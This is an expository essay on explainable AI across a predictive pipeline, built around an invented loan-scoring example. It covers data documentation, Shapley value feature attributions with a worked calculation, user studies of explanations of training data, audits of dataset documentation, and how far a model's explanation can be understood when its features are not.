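# Explaining a whole predictive pipeline, from data to model to prediction

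## The stages of a predictive pipeline and what can be explained at each

A predictive pipeline has four stages: data collection, preprocessing, model fitting and prediction. People collect past examples and prepare the data, then a learning algorithm fits a machine-learning model, which is a program that makes predictions about new cases. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, and most of its methods address the last stage. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, reviewed earlier surveys of the field and found that most concentrate on explaining predictions, while only a few cover the data.

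Much of what shapes a prediction happens in earlier stages of the pipeline. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) groups the harms machine learning can cause people by the stage where they begin (data generation, model building, evaluation or deployment) and stresses that people make important choices far outside model building.

### One loan application

A lender that wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan can start with records of past borrowers. These include application forms, payment histories, reports from a credit bureau (a company that compiles people's borrowing records) and whether the borrower repaid each loan. A model cannot use these records as they stand. Some incomes are missing, so an analyst fills the gaps with the median income. Occupations are free text, so the analyst sorts them into groups and turns each group into a column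 of zeros and ones. All such work between collecting the data and fitting the model is called preprocessing. It produces the model's features, which are input variables such as the number of missed payments.

A learning algorithm then searches for the model that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who did not. Months later, a new applicant sends in a form. The lender's software prepares her details in the same way, the model returns a risk score above the lender's cut-off, and the lender turns her down.

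Real credit scoring is more elaborate but follows a similar outline. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a technical report by FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score. FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and it gives interpretability as one reason. The features include zero-or-one variables that mark which range a person's debt ratio or number of late payments falls into. Someone had to set those ranges, so even a model chosen for its simplicity depends on earlier decisions that its weights do not show.

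The applicant, a regulator or the lender's staff may want an explanation at any stage, and the kind of explanation differs between stages.

| Stage | What happens in the loan case | What someone might ask | What can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The lender gathers forms, payment histories and bureau reports | Whose loans are in these records? Are there people like me among them? | The source, size and coverage of the data; summary statistics; known gaps |
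| Preprocessing | An analyst fills gaps, groups occupations and encodes them as numbers | I left my income blank. What did you put there? | A list of the changes, with values before and after |
| Model fitting | An algorithm fits a model to the old loans | What exactly does the model predict? Which features matter most overall? | A statement of the task and the measure of error; feature importance; a simplified copy of the model |
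| Prediction | The model scores the applicant | Why did you refuse me? What would have to change? | Each feature's share in the score; similar past cases; a small change that would alter the result |

Users ask about training data as well as predictions, according to *Questioning the AI* (Liao and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the users of their AI products. The interviews used a bank of questions in nine categories: the input data, the output, performance, how the model works in general, and five kinds of question about single cases, such as why, why not and what if. The designers often ranked the question of why the system had made a particular prediction near the top. Questions about training data arose mainly when people were getting to know a system and judging what it could do, and covered sample size, missing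 data, bias and the sampling of critical subgroups. Users also asked questions outside the nine categories, including what a term meant and why the model used a certain feature. Because the study relies on designers' accounts of their users, and all the designers came from one company, the ranking may not apply to someone a lender has just refused.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 lay people through a job agency and an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. They described to each participant either an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for geriatric care, and asked whether the system should go into use. Before deciding, participants could question the lead researcher, and they asked about the data, the technical specifications, how people would use the system and the context around it. Those who saw high risks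 asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. An applicant who distrusts the lender might likewise first ask why the lender uses a model at all, a question not covered in the table.

### What counts as an explanation

A lender could truthfully answer every question in the table without improving the applicant's understanding. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, allow for this by defining explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". In their view, either the recipient or the explaining system has to reason about transparent information on the model, and what the recipient can understand from it depends on her background knowledge.

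Their example is the decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a branching series of tests such as "more than two missed payments?". A small tree is both transparent and explainable to a reader who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. A very large tree is just as transparent, since every test is visible, but hardly anyone can reason about it as a whole. Software can help by doing part of the reasoning, for instance by finding a nearby branch that ends in a different prediction. Lay readers can also misinterpret a structure they can see. Sokol and Flach cite experiments by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training assumed that the feature in a tree's first test was the most important one, which is not always true.

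A stage is opaque when a given reader cannot understand its content or how it works. The credit bureau may withhold how it arrives at an entry, the analyst who grouped the occupations may have left without writing down the rule, or the rule may be on file as a formula that the applicant cannot read. Opacity depends on the reader, since a column named `occ_grp_7` may be perfectly clear to the analyst who made it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes systems that are black boxes because their owners keep them secret from systems too complex for any human to comprehend. Sokol and Flach accept the distinction but place both kinds on a continuous spectrum of understanding, where a system's position varies with the person looking at it.

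This definition is demanding, and it makes explanations hard to test. Schmude and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which stores information, from understanding, which connects and applies it. An applicant shows knowledge by reciting her risk score, and some understanding by working out how the score would change if she paid off another loan. In their interviews, participants grew more confident after hearing explanations but still had several kinds of difficulty, including trouble judging how much they had understood. Recipients' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has worked.

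We can also use the definition to sort the answers in the table. Sokol and Flach doubt that any pure explanation of data exists beyond summary statistics and short descriptions. A bare statistic, such as the share of past borrowers who defaulted, gives a property of the data and may not count as an explanation, but a description such as "these two features are highly correlated" can lead to understanding. They add that data are already a partial and subjective model of the world, with assumptions and measurement errors. For example, whether a payment is recorded as "missed" depends on how many days late it has to be. Explanations of a model are supposed to hold for its behaviour in general, or for a whole group of cases, while explanations of a prediction concern one case and need not hold for the next applicant.

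Paterakis and colleagues divide the work more finely, asking for separate explanations of the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output and its quality. The set-up is easy to overlook. In the loan case, somebody decided that the model should predict, say, a default within two years rather than the lender's eventual loss, and somebody chose how to count errors. An explanation of the applicant's score includes neither decision.

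### Two claims about the pipeline as a whole

Sokol and Flach write that any part of the process that produces a prediction can be opaque, so a comprehensive explanation may need to cover the whole process, from how people collected and processed the data to what the model assumes and what its predictions mean. They suggest that one interface might combine these explanations. They also warn that each explanation reflects only a fragment of the system's behaviour, possibly a distorted one, and that a reader who receives many of them can be overwhelmed or find that some seem to contradict others.

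The process runs from data through models to predictions, so the later parts depend on the earlier ones. Sokol and Flach also claim that explanations of the later parts depend on explanations of the earlier ones. For example, they say that if data attributes are incomprehensible, explanations of models and predictions "expressed in terms of these ..." will be opaque too. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that `occ_grp_7` raised her risk score. The statement may be accurate and the method behind it sound, but she can't use it unless she learns what the column stands for.

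With this qualifier, Sokol and Flach's claim is close to a truism about language, that a sentence is no clearer than the words in it. They did not make the much stronger claim that an incomprehensible input spoils every later explanation. The lender could still show the applicant the original application forms of three similar borrowers and what became of their loans, which would explain something about her prediction without mentioning any encoded column. It could also translate the column back into the occupations it contains.

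*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, contrasts a prediction explained through a room's temperature with one explained through a squared sum of the room's temperature and its height. For inputs like the squared sum, it already suggests both remedies: giving the reader a list of the data transformations, or switching to an explanation by examples. How much the directional claim rules out in practice depends on how well such remedies work, which only experiments can show. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* is a conceptual review and reports no experiments on this.

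Five years earlier, Lipton made a related point about models that people hope to read directly. He calls a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations can be explained intuitively. This requires individually interpretable inputs, which rules out some models with highly engineered or anonymous features, however simple their arithmetic. Lipton's condition concerns a model's transparency, while Sokol and Flach's claim also covers post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model. Lipton also warns that clear features do not make a linear model's weights safe to take at face value, because a feature's weight can change sign when other features are added. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

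### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Among explanations of single predictions, the kind most exposed to the directional claim is also one of the most popular. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. In the additive version, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines compactly, the numbers sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference output:

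$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for the case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the reference output and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. The reference output comes from a baseline, the case or set of cases with which the attribution compares $x$. Every attribution of this sort involves a comparison, even if it is not mentioned. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that multiplying a linear model's weight by the feature's value implicitly compares that value with zero, although the product looks like the feature's plain contribution.

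For models that are not linear, a feature's effect depends on the values of the others, and one needs a rule for dividing the credit. The usual rule comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it through a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of colleagues, note how much the profit rises when she joins the group, and average those rises with suitable weights. The result is her Shapley value. For player $i$ out of a set $D$ it is

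$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $S$ runs over the groups, or coalitions, that do not contain $i$, and $v(S)$ is what the coalition $S$ earns. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is also the player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could arrive.

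When this is applied to a model, the features are the players. A present feature takes the applicant's value, and an absent one takes the baseline's. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this variant Baseline Shapley.

A toy version of the lender's model is small enough to work through by hand. Let $x_1$ be the number of missed payments, $x_2$ the number of other open loans, and let the risk score be

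$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The model forgives one blemish and counts every further one. The applicant has two missed payments and one other loan, so her case is (2, 1). The baseline is a spotless applicant, (0, 0). There are four coalitions:

| Features at the applicant's values | Input to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| missed payments | (2, 0) | 1 |
| other loans | (0, 1) | 0 |
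| both | (2, 1) | 2 |

With two features, both weights in the formula equal ½. Missed payments add 1 when they come first (from 0 to 1) and 2 when they come second (from 0 to 2), so their attribution is 1.5. The other loan adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.5. The attributions sum to 2, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

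Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when the baseline's score stays the same. If the same applicant is compared with someone who has one missed payment and no other loans, (1, 0), whose score is also 0, the coalition values become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the attributions are 1 and 1. Missed payments now make up half of the explanation instead of three quarters, although the model and the applicant are the same. The shares differ because part of the applicant's record uses up the one free blemish when the baseline is spotless, but the second baseline has already used it up.

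The number of coalitions doubles with each feature, so a model with 20 features has 1,048,576 of them, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, now a widely used family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for model predictions. They also showed that only one solution in the class of additive attributions has certain desirable properties. That result takes the coalition values as given, but there are several ways to set them. One can average over many past borrowers instead of using a single baseline, or fill in the absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. With the second method, Chen and colleagues note, correlated features share the credit even if the model does not directly use all of them.

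Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the different versions give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning. That seems too strong for any one version, since the theorem still holds within a fixed set-up. But it is a fair warning about the phrase "the Shapley value of a feature", which is incomplete until somebody says how absent features get their values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that whoever publishes the numbers should publish the assumptions with them. A lender that sends the applicant the figures 1.5 and 0.5 would have to tell her that it compared her with someone who has never missed a payment and has no other loans.

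## Explaining the data and how they were collected

Even if a lender stated its baseline in full, the applicant would still know nothing about the past loans the lender used to build its model. Suppose the lender's file holds 40,000 loans, of which 3,200 ended in default. The class ratio, 8% defaults to 92% repayments, is a summary statistic, and anyone who counts the rows gets the same figure. "The classes are badly imbalanced" is a descriptor, which compares the figure with a standard, in this case equal numbers of both outcomes. Sokol and Flach note that a descriptor can be contrastive, meaning that it can compare the data with an alternative, and people tend to prefer explanations of that form. An applicant who knew about the imbalance would be less impressed to hear that the model is right 92% of the time, because a program that predicted repayment for everybody would do equally well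 on these loans.

Data are hard to explain without a model because the standard for what counts as a pattern has to come from outside the table. *Explaining Data*, a set of teaching slides by Sokol, uses the Iris dataset, a table of measurements of 150 flowers. A quarter of the petals are 1.6 cm long or less and half are 4.35 cm or more, so the mean of 3.76 cm is a poor guide to either group. "The data are bimodal" (they form two humps) is a far better summary, but it depends on how wide the bars of the histogram are and how deep a dip between two humps must be to count. Calling two measurements "highly correlated" also requires a threshold, and a method that sorts the flowers into clusters usually needs a number of clusters or some equivalent setting. Sokol concludes that explaining data usually takes some modelling assumptions, and that choosing the settings can be tricky.

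### Assumptions already in the records

The data are already a partial model of the world, with measurement errors and sometimes, Sokol and Flach add, cultural biases, so leaving the table uninterpreted doesn't avoid the problem.

The loan file is incomplete because it shows repayment only for applicants who received loans. Suppose the lender refused another 10,000 applicants over the same years. If they would have defaulted at the same 8% rate as the borrowers, the rate for all 50,000 applicants would also be 8%. If 30% of them would have defaulted, the overall rate would be 12.4%. An analyst can't tell from the file which figure is closer.

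Measurement error is more familiar than cultural bias. For example, borrowers round up their incomes, and a bank holiday can make a payment reach the account a day late. Sokol and Flach give the question "How much is a lot?" as an example of cultural bias. If the lender's form asks whether the applicant has "significant other debts", two people who owe the same sum may answer differently because one of them grew up in a family that did not think of a car loan as debt. The column then records a mixture of debts and attitudes to debt, although its heading mentions only debts.

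Even a flawless calculation of the default rate depends on how someone defined default and which customers they chose, and readers can learn about those choices only if someone writes them down. This is true even though one could object that calling all this a "model" stretches the word, since a list of payments doesn't predict anything.

### Datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels

Several groups proposed standard forms for doing so in 2018. The best known comes from Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, who borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow the life of a dataset:

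- Motivation: why did someone create it, for whom, and who paid?
- Composition: what does each row represent, is the dataset a sample, and what is missing from it?
- Collection: how, when and by whom did the data come in, and did the people concerned know and consent?
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did anyone do to the raw data, and did they keep the originals?
- Uses, distribution and maintenance: who has used the data and for what, who else will get them, and who looks after them?

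Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and they oppose automating the datasheet for the same reason. They acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and they did not intend it for tracking provenance.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed for natural language processing, focus on the people behind a text. They record why the compilers chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts use, who spoke or wrote them and in what situation, and who annotated them. A lender might want a similar record for occupations entered as free text, since "engineer" means different things in different countries and trades.

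The Dataset Nutrition Label, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, imitates the nutrition panel on a food packet. It combines written facts about a dataset's origin and variables with quantities that software can calculate, such as summary statistics, plots of pairs of variables and correlations with a trusted outside source. It is the most quantitative of the three formats, and it can also include a probabilistic model of the data, which openly introduces modelling assumptions.

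### A sheet for the loan records

Here is a short datasheet for the loan file. The questions are adapted from Gebru and colleagues, and the answers are invented.

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Why do these data exist? | We kept them to run our loan accounts. We reused them for credit scoring in 2023. |
| Which loans do they cover? | All 40,000 personal loans that we granted from January 2018 to December 2020. |
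| Who is missing? | The 10,000 applicants we refused, and everyone who never applied. Borrowers under 21 make up 1% of the file, because we did not lend to them before 2020. |
| Which values are missing? | Income, for 6,000 loans. Nearly all come from branches where the paper form made the question optional. |
| Who labelled default? | Our software marked a loan as defaulted once a payment was 90 days late. Collections staff could remove the mark and did not record why. |
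| Over what period? | We followed each loan for 24 months, so the last outcomes date from December 2022. |
| Where did the data come from? | Borrowers' forms, our own accounts and a credit bureau, which does not tell us how it corrects its entries. |
| Are there known errors? | Until June 2020 our software logged payment deferrals agreed by phone as missed payments. |

The labelling matters because if staff removed the mark mostly for borrowers who rang to argue, the model has partly learned to predict who argues. The period matters too, because many of these loans ran through the pandemic, when relief schemes may have kept some struggling borrowers from defaulting. An analyst could not discover either problem by calculating more statistics from the file.

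The lender can answer most of these questions because it made most of the records. People who document somebody else's data have a harder time. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), which adapts the form for machine translation, notes that the expert filling it in will rarely know much about how the data were collected and preprocessed, and so probably can't say whether either might affect future uses. The lender has the same problem with the bureau's entries.

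### What people do with explanations of data

Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who create or use datasets. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested the idea with people who receive a model's predictions. They first interviewed 17 participants about a prototype, then dropped its questions about a dataset's creators, funding and maintenance because participants had understood the answers but found them of little use. The revised version was a web page with five expandable categories: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. Each category contained questions with short answers, and bar graphs showed the demographics.

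Of the 30 people recruited for the main study, 27 finished: nine with some training in machine learning, eight from computing or engineering without it, and ten from other backgrounds. Each participant read about four imaginary systems and looked at an explanation of each one's training data. The explanations for a bail-recommendation system and a facial-expression recogniser contained warning signs such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and past problems with the dataset. Those for a university-admissions system and a speech recogniser described fairly balanced data.

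Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, with a median score of 31 against 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42. They also rated these systems as fairer, with a median of 22.5 against 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. Both differences were statistically significant, while expertise had no significant effect on any measure. In interviews, all 27 participants said that the explanations had affected their trust. Five said their trust rose simply because an organisation offered an explanation. The other 22 based their trust on what the explanations contained, and 18 participants named demographics as the most influential part.

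The study can't show that explaining the data improves people's judgement, because it had no group without explanations. It only compares explanations that describe sound data with explanations that reveal problems. The problems also always appeared with the same two systems, and some people may distrust bail algorithms whatever the data look like. The decisions were hypothetical, and Anik and Bunt list the lack of behavioural measures as a key limitation. The study does support the more modest conclusion that lay readers could follow this kind of information and that their ratings changed in a sensible direction.

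By contrast, explanations of models had mixed effects on trust and no positive effect on perceived fairness in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies. Perhaps people already know how to judge demographics. The difference may also arise because the studies tested different questions, since varying the content of an explanation doesn't test whether having one helps.

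Anik and Bunt have since run two more studies. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), they asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a narrative or as questions and answers. The format affected what the critiques emphasised and how accurate they were. Anik's project summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), reports that readers of the narrative connected several issues, while those with questions and answers were more precise but missed problems they had not thought to ask about. This is a concern for datasheets, which are lists of questions, although a reader who goes through the whole list would avoid it.

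The second study, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), compared detailed explanations of training data with summaries. Its 32 participants preferred the detailed versions and reported more trust, fairness and understanding with them, but the detailed versions took more mental effort. Hiding the details until the reader asked for them did not reliably reduce that effort.

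Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious about the same results in a companion position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They point out that people can feel they understand more without understanding more. They had tried to measure actual understanding by the accuracy of participants' critiques, but they concede that this is a limited proxy, partly because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, which might have let them confirm a first impression.

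Detail can also be used to mislead people deliberately. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment with a biased model and three amounts of accompanying information. The fullest version added histograms of a candidate's feature scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. The researchers expected the extra detail to win the model undeserved trust and, judging by the title, concluded that it did. A lender could likewise publish attractive charts of its loan data to win trust in a discriminatory model.

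### How much documentation exists

All of these experiments gave participants an explanation. Outside the laboratory, an explanation is possible only if someone has recorded the facts, and often nobody has recorded how the data were collected.

*CroissantMiner* (2026), the largest recent count, checks 602 papers that introduce datasets against 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing data. On average, the papers contain 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%. Names, descriptions and creators appear in over 99% of the papers, and use cases and limitations in over 90%. The period of collection, the data missing from the collection and the method for filling gaps each appear in fewer than a quarter. A loan sheet with the same omissions would not say who is missing from the data or what period the data cover, which are two of the answers that matter most.

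In an older audit, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023) took 25 popular datasets from each of four public repositories and checked their download pages for each item on a list drawn largely from the datasheet questions. Very few of the 100 datasets reached 50% completeness.

| Item | Share of applicable datasets with the item |
|---|---|
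| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Description of the rows | 92% |
| How the data were acquired and collected | 53% |
| Sampling, preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Consent of the people in the data | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The two audits use different lists and different sources, so the gap between 64% and under 50% is not evidence of progress. Both found that the period of collection is usually missing. Popular datasets may also make documentation look more complete than it generally is. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which scores the documentation cards that accompany shared models and datasets, found that more popular datasets tend to have more complete cards. Cards were less complete where crowdworkers had done the annotation (a rank correlation of −0.38), so it may be hardest to find out who labelled the data in datasets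 with the most labellers.

Rondina and colleagues also noticed that documentation depends heavily on the repository. Every Kaggle and OpenML page in their sample had summary statistics and no Hugging Face page did, because the first two sites build them into the page. A site can do that for anything software can calculate, which doesn't include the reason 6,000 incomes are blank. A required field might prompt the creator to explain, although Gebru and colleagues would worry about people filling it in without thinking. Software that extracts documentation from papers, as in *CroissantMiner*, is also limited to what an author wrote.

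Both audits cover only data that someone chose to publish, so they include no figures for lenders' private files or for the training data that many language model developers do not release.

### From the loan file to one refusal

Even a perfect datasheet cannot explain to the applicant why the lender rejected her and accepted someone else, because the datasheet is the same for both. Six of the 27 participants in the 2021 study said that information about the data was not enough to judge fairness, and three of them, all with training in machine learning, wanted to know which factors drove the decisions. Anik and Bunt now suggest adding a warning label to explanations of the data, saying that they help people judge the data's coverage and limitations but do not verify that any individual prediction is correct or fair.

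The label seems right, and readers need it. One participant in 2021 imagined being a rejected applicant from India who found that Indians made up 1% of the training data and concluded that the model had not learned about people like them. The 1% figure is a good reason to ask for the model's error rate among Indian applicants, but it does not establish an error. In the loan file, 1% is 400 borrowers, which may be enough if their repayments follow the same pattern as everyone else's, and far too few if they don't.

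The objection is weaker than it appears, because people can use general facts to challenge particular decisions. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) proposes extending datasheets and data-centric explanations to the assumptions that developers take for granted, so that those affected can contest them. The last row of the loan sheet, for example, would help an applicant who borrowed from the same lender in 2019 and agreed by phone to defer two payments. She could work out that her two "missed payments" are probably an error in the lender's records, which she could not have learned from a feature attribution, however accurate. To find out whether the error led to her rejection, the lender would have to correct the entry and run the model again.

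## Why a model's explanation is only as understandable as its features

Suppose the lender corrects the applicant's payment record, runs the model again and still turns her down. When she asks why, the lender's software can produce a feature attribution or another kind of explanation. A rule gives conditions that were enough for a refusal, such as two missed payments and an income below $30,000. A plot shows how the score changes as one feature changes, and a counterfactual gives a small change that would have got her the loan. All of these explanations are about features. By default, the software takes the features' names and values from the table the model received, which may look nothing like the form she filled in.

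Her income is $25,040. Before fitting the model, the analyst standardised all the incomes by subtracting the average ($32,000) and dividing by the standard deviation ($12,000), a measure of how widely incomes vary. Her income became −0.58, in a column named `inc_std`. The attribution is now "`inc_std` = −0.58, share +0.29", and in the counterfactual, `inc_std` rises to −0.08. That means earning another $6,000 a year, but she can't work that out without the standard deviation.

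A simpler model would not help her. If the lender used a linear model with a weight of −0.5 on `inc_std`, she could read the whole model on one sheet of paper and confirm that −0.5 × −0.58 is 0.29, but she still would not learn that the calculation concerned her salary.

Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, ran into this problem while explaining a model that estimates household income. Social workers in Costa Rica use the model to assess families' living standards. The researchers rated how badly unreadable inputs affect 14 explanation methods, based on their own judgement rather than measurements. They rated all 11 methods that work by altering a case's features and observing how the prediction changes, including SHAP, as severely affected. They rated the three that compare a case with other cases, including counterfactuals, as moderately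 affected, because a whole case is easier to translate into readable terms.

### A fraud dataset with nameless features

The lender could give the applicant the two constants, but users of the *creditcard* dataset (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) have nothing comparable. The dataset contains 284,807 card transactions that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. It came from a collaboration between the payments company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) describes it as the most widely used dataset for detecting credit-card fraud.

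Its features V1 to V28 are principal components, which are weighted sums of the original features:

$$V_k = w_{k1}x_1 + w_{k2}x_2 + \dots + w_{kp}x_p$$

Here the $x$'s are the original features with their averages subtracted, and the $w$'s are weights. Principal component analysis picks the weights so that the first component varies as much as possible across the transactions, the second varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A single component can therefore mix, for example, the time since the last purchase, the type of shop and the country. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues withheld the original features and further background on the data to protect confidentiality. Only the amount and the number of seconds since the first transaction were left untransformed.

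Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, fitted a model to these data that anyone can inspect in full. It adds up one curve per feature and terms for some pairs of features. For one fraudulent transaction, the model returned a fraud probability of 0.927. V14, which seems to have had the value −3.46 in that transaction, pushed the prediction furthest towards fraud, and V12 and V4 also pushed it strongly that way. A fraud investigator can't do much with this, because she can't ask a cardholder about a V14 of −3.46 as she could about a purchase in another country.

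The attribution was still useful to the people who built the model. Fazel and colleagues used feature importance to cut the model from 30 features to 18. Its ROC-AUC (the chance that it ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate transaction) was 0.983 with 18 features and 0.981 with all 30. Pruning a model only requires telling the features apart. For the same reason, *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (2025) used SHAP to rank hundreds of features in another fraud dataset, many with obscured meanings, after finding that plotting them directly had limited value.

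*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) uses four features with ordinary names: the transaction's amount, frequency, change of location and hour. Five banking audit and compliance professionals gave the SHAP explanations for 20 flagged transactions an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. The sample is small, and because the professionals rated the explanations as a whole, the score doesn't show how much the feature names contributed.

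An explanation can sometimes use named features even when the data is confidential. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a credit model that works on privacy-protected inputs, and traces an applicant's high risk score to the original credit variables instead of an opaque coordinate. Producing such an explanation requires access to the original variables, which outside users of the Brussels dataset don't have.

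### Confusion in five fields

Features with names can also confuse people. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) worked on projects in five fields, introducing machine learning to specialists who had no experience of it. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, they report that confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model in every field.

| Field | Users | Trouble with the features | What users needed |
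|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Social workers deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate | Confusing wording; features with no obvious link to risk, such as food aid | Natural wording and plausible features |
| Online education | People who design and teach courses | Many detailed measures, such as hours of video watched | Broader concepts, such as participation, with a clear account of what went into them |
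| Cybersecurity | Analysts responding to possible attacks | Totals, such as the number of failed look-ups of internet addresses | The relevant log entries, with the addresses themselves |
| Healthcare | Six clinicians, with 17.5 years of experience on average, assessing the risk of complications after heart surgery | Aggregates, such as average heart rate | The original signal over time |
| Satellite monitoring | Six specialists looking for anomalies in sensor data | Filled-in values that looked like real ones | Marks on the filled-in values |

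Users have conflicting needs. Course designers wanted details combined into broader concepts, while clinicians and security analysts wanted to see the details behind the aggregates. A developer can't decide how much detail makes a feature interpretable without knowing who will read it and what their job is.

The child-welfare project is the best evidence that a simple model is not enough to make an explanation understandable. The model was a lasso regression, a linear model fitted in a way that sets many of its weights to zero. It took in over 400 human-designed features, on matters such as demographics, criminal history and earlier referrals, and produced a risk score from 1 to 20. In a series of user studies, Zytek and colleagues showed screeners the score along with each feature's contribution. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type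 of explanation. These are observations from collaborations, though, and the team did not run the same model with better features to measure how much of the confusion and distrust went away.

### Readable names that still confuse

One feature in the child-welfare model appeared as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", which can confuse a screener even though every word is ordinary English. The phrase comes from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, as the lender's analyst did with groups of occupations. The case file records one role for each child, but after encoding, the explanation may list several roles the child does not have, each with its own contribution. A screener who sees a positive number next to "sibling is FALSE" has to work out whether the risk went up because the child is not a sibling, and what role the child has instead.

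A clearly worded feature can still be hard to make sense of. One expert objected to a feature recording that both parents' dates of birth were missing, which appeared as significantly lowering the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The expert understood the feature but could see no reason for the effect. Missing dates might really go with lower risk in the records, perhaps because of how staff fill in forms for minor cases, or the model might have picked up a coincidence, and renaming the feature would not help the expert work out which.

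A clear feature name can also leave the calculation vague. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a student's "test grade over time", which could be the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

Researchers are vague about what makes a feature interpretable. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention both machine learning and interpretable features, or a close synonym. They found 106, compared with 13,104 in the same venues that mention machine learning and features of any kind. Forty-seven of the 106 mention interpretable features without elaborating, and only 30 offer a definition or a measure, however brief. Seven of the 30 count a feature as interpretable if people chose or designed it, or would have chosen something similar. The child-welfare features would meet this criterion. Only one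 paper measured interpretability with a user study, in which 35 people used a feature's formula to calculate its value.

### Different readers, different properties

Zytek and colleagues propose replacing the single word "interpretable" with a list of properties that a feature can have separately. The loan examples below are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Example from the loan model | Mainly for |
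|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Missed payments | Developers and theorists |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | A column of zeros and ones instead of the word "driver" | Developers and theorists |
| Model-ready | In the exact form used to train the model | `inc_std` = −0.58 | Developers and theorists |
| Readable | In words or codes the reader knows | "Standardised income", not `inc_std` | Decision makers and people affected |
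| Human-worded | Phrased as the reader would phrase it | "Occupation: driver", not "occupation is driver: TRUE" | Decision makers and people affected |
| Understandable | A real quantity the reader can reason about | Yearly income, not its logarithm | Decision makers and people affected |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to expect a link with the outcome | Missed payments, but not a missing date of birth | Everyone |
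| Abstract concept | Combines several features into an idea that specialists use | "Repayment record" | Everyone |
| Trackable | Linked to the raw data behind it | An average balance shown with the monthly balances | Everyone |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it | "Payments missed in the past 24 months" | Everyone |

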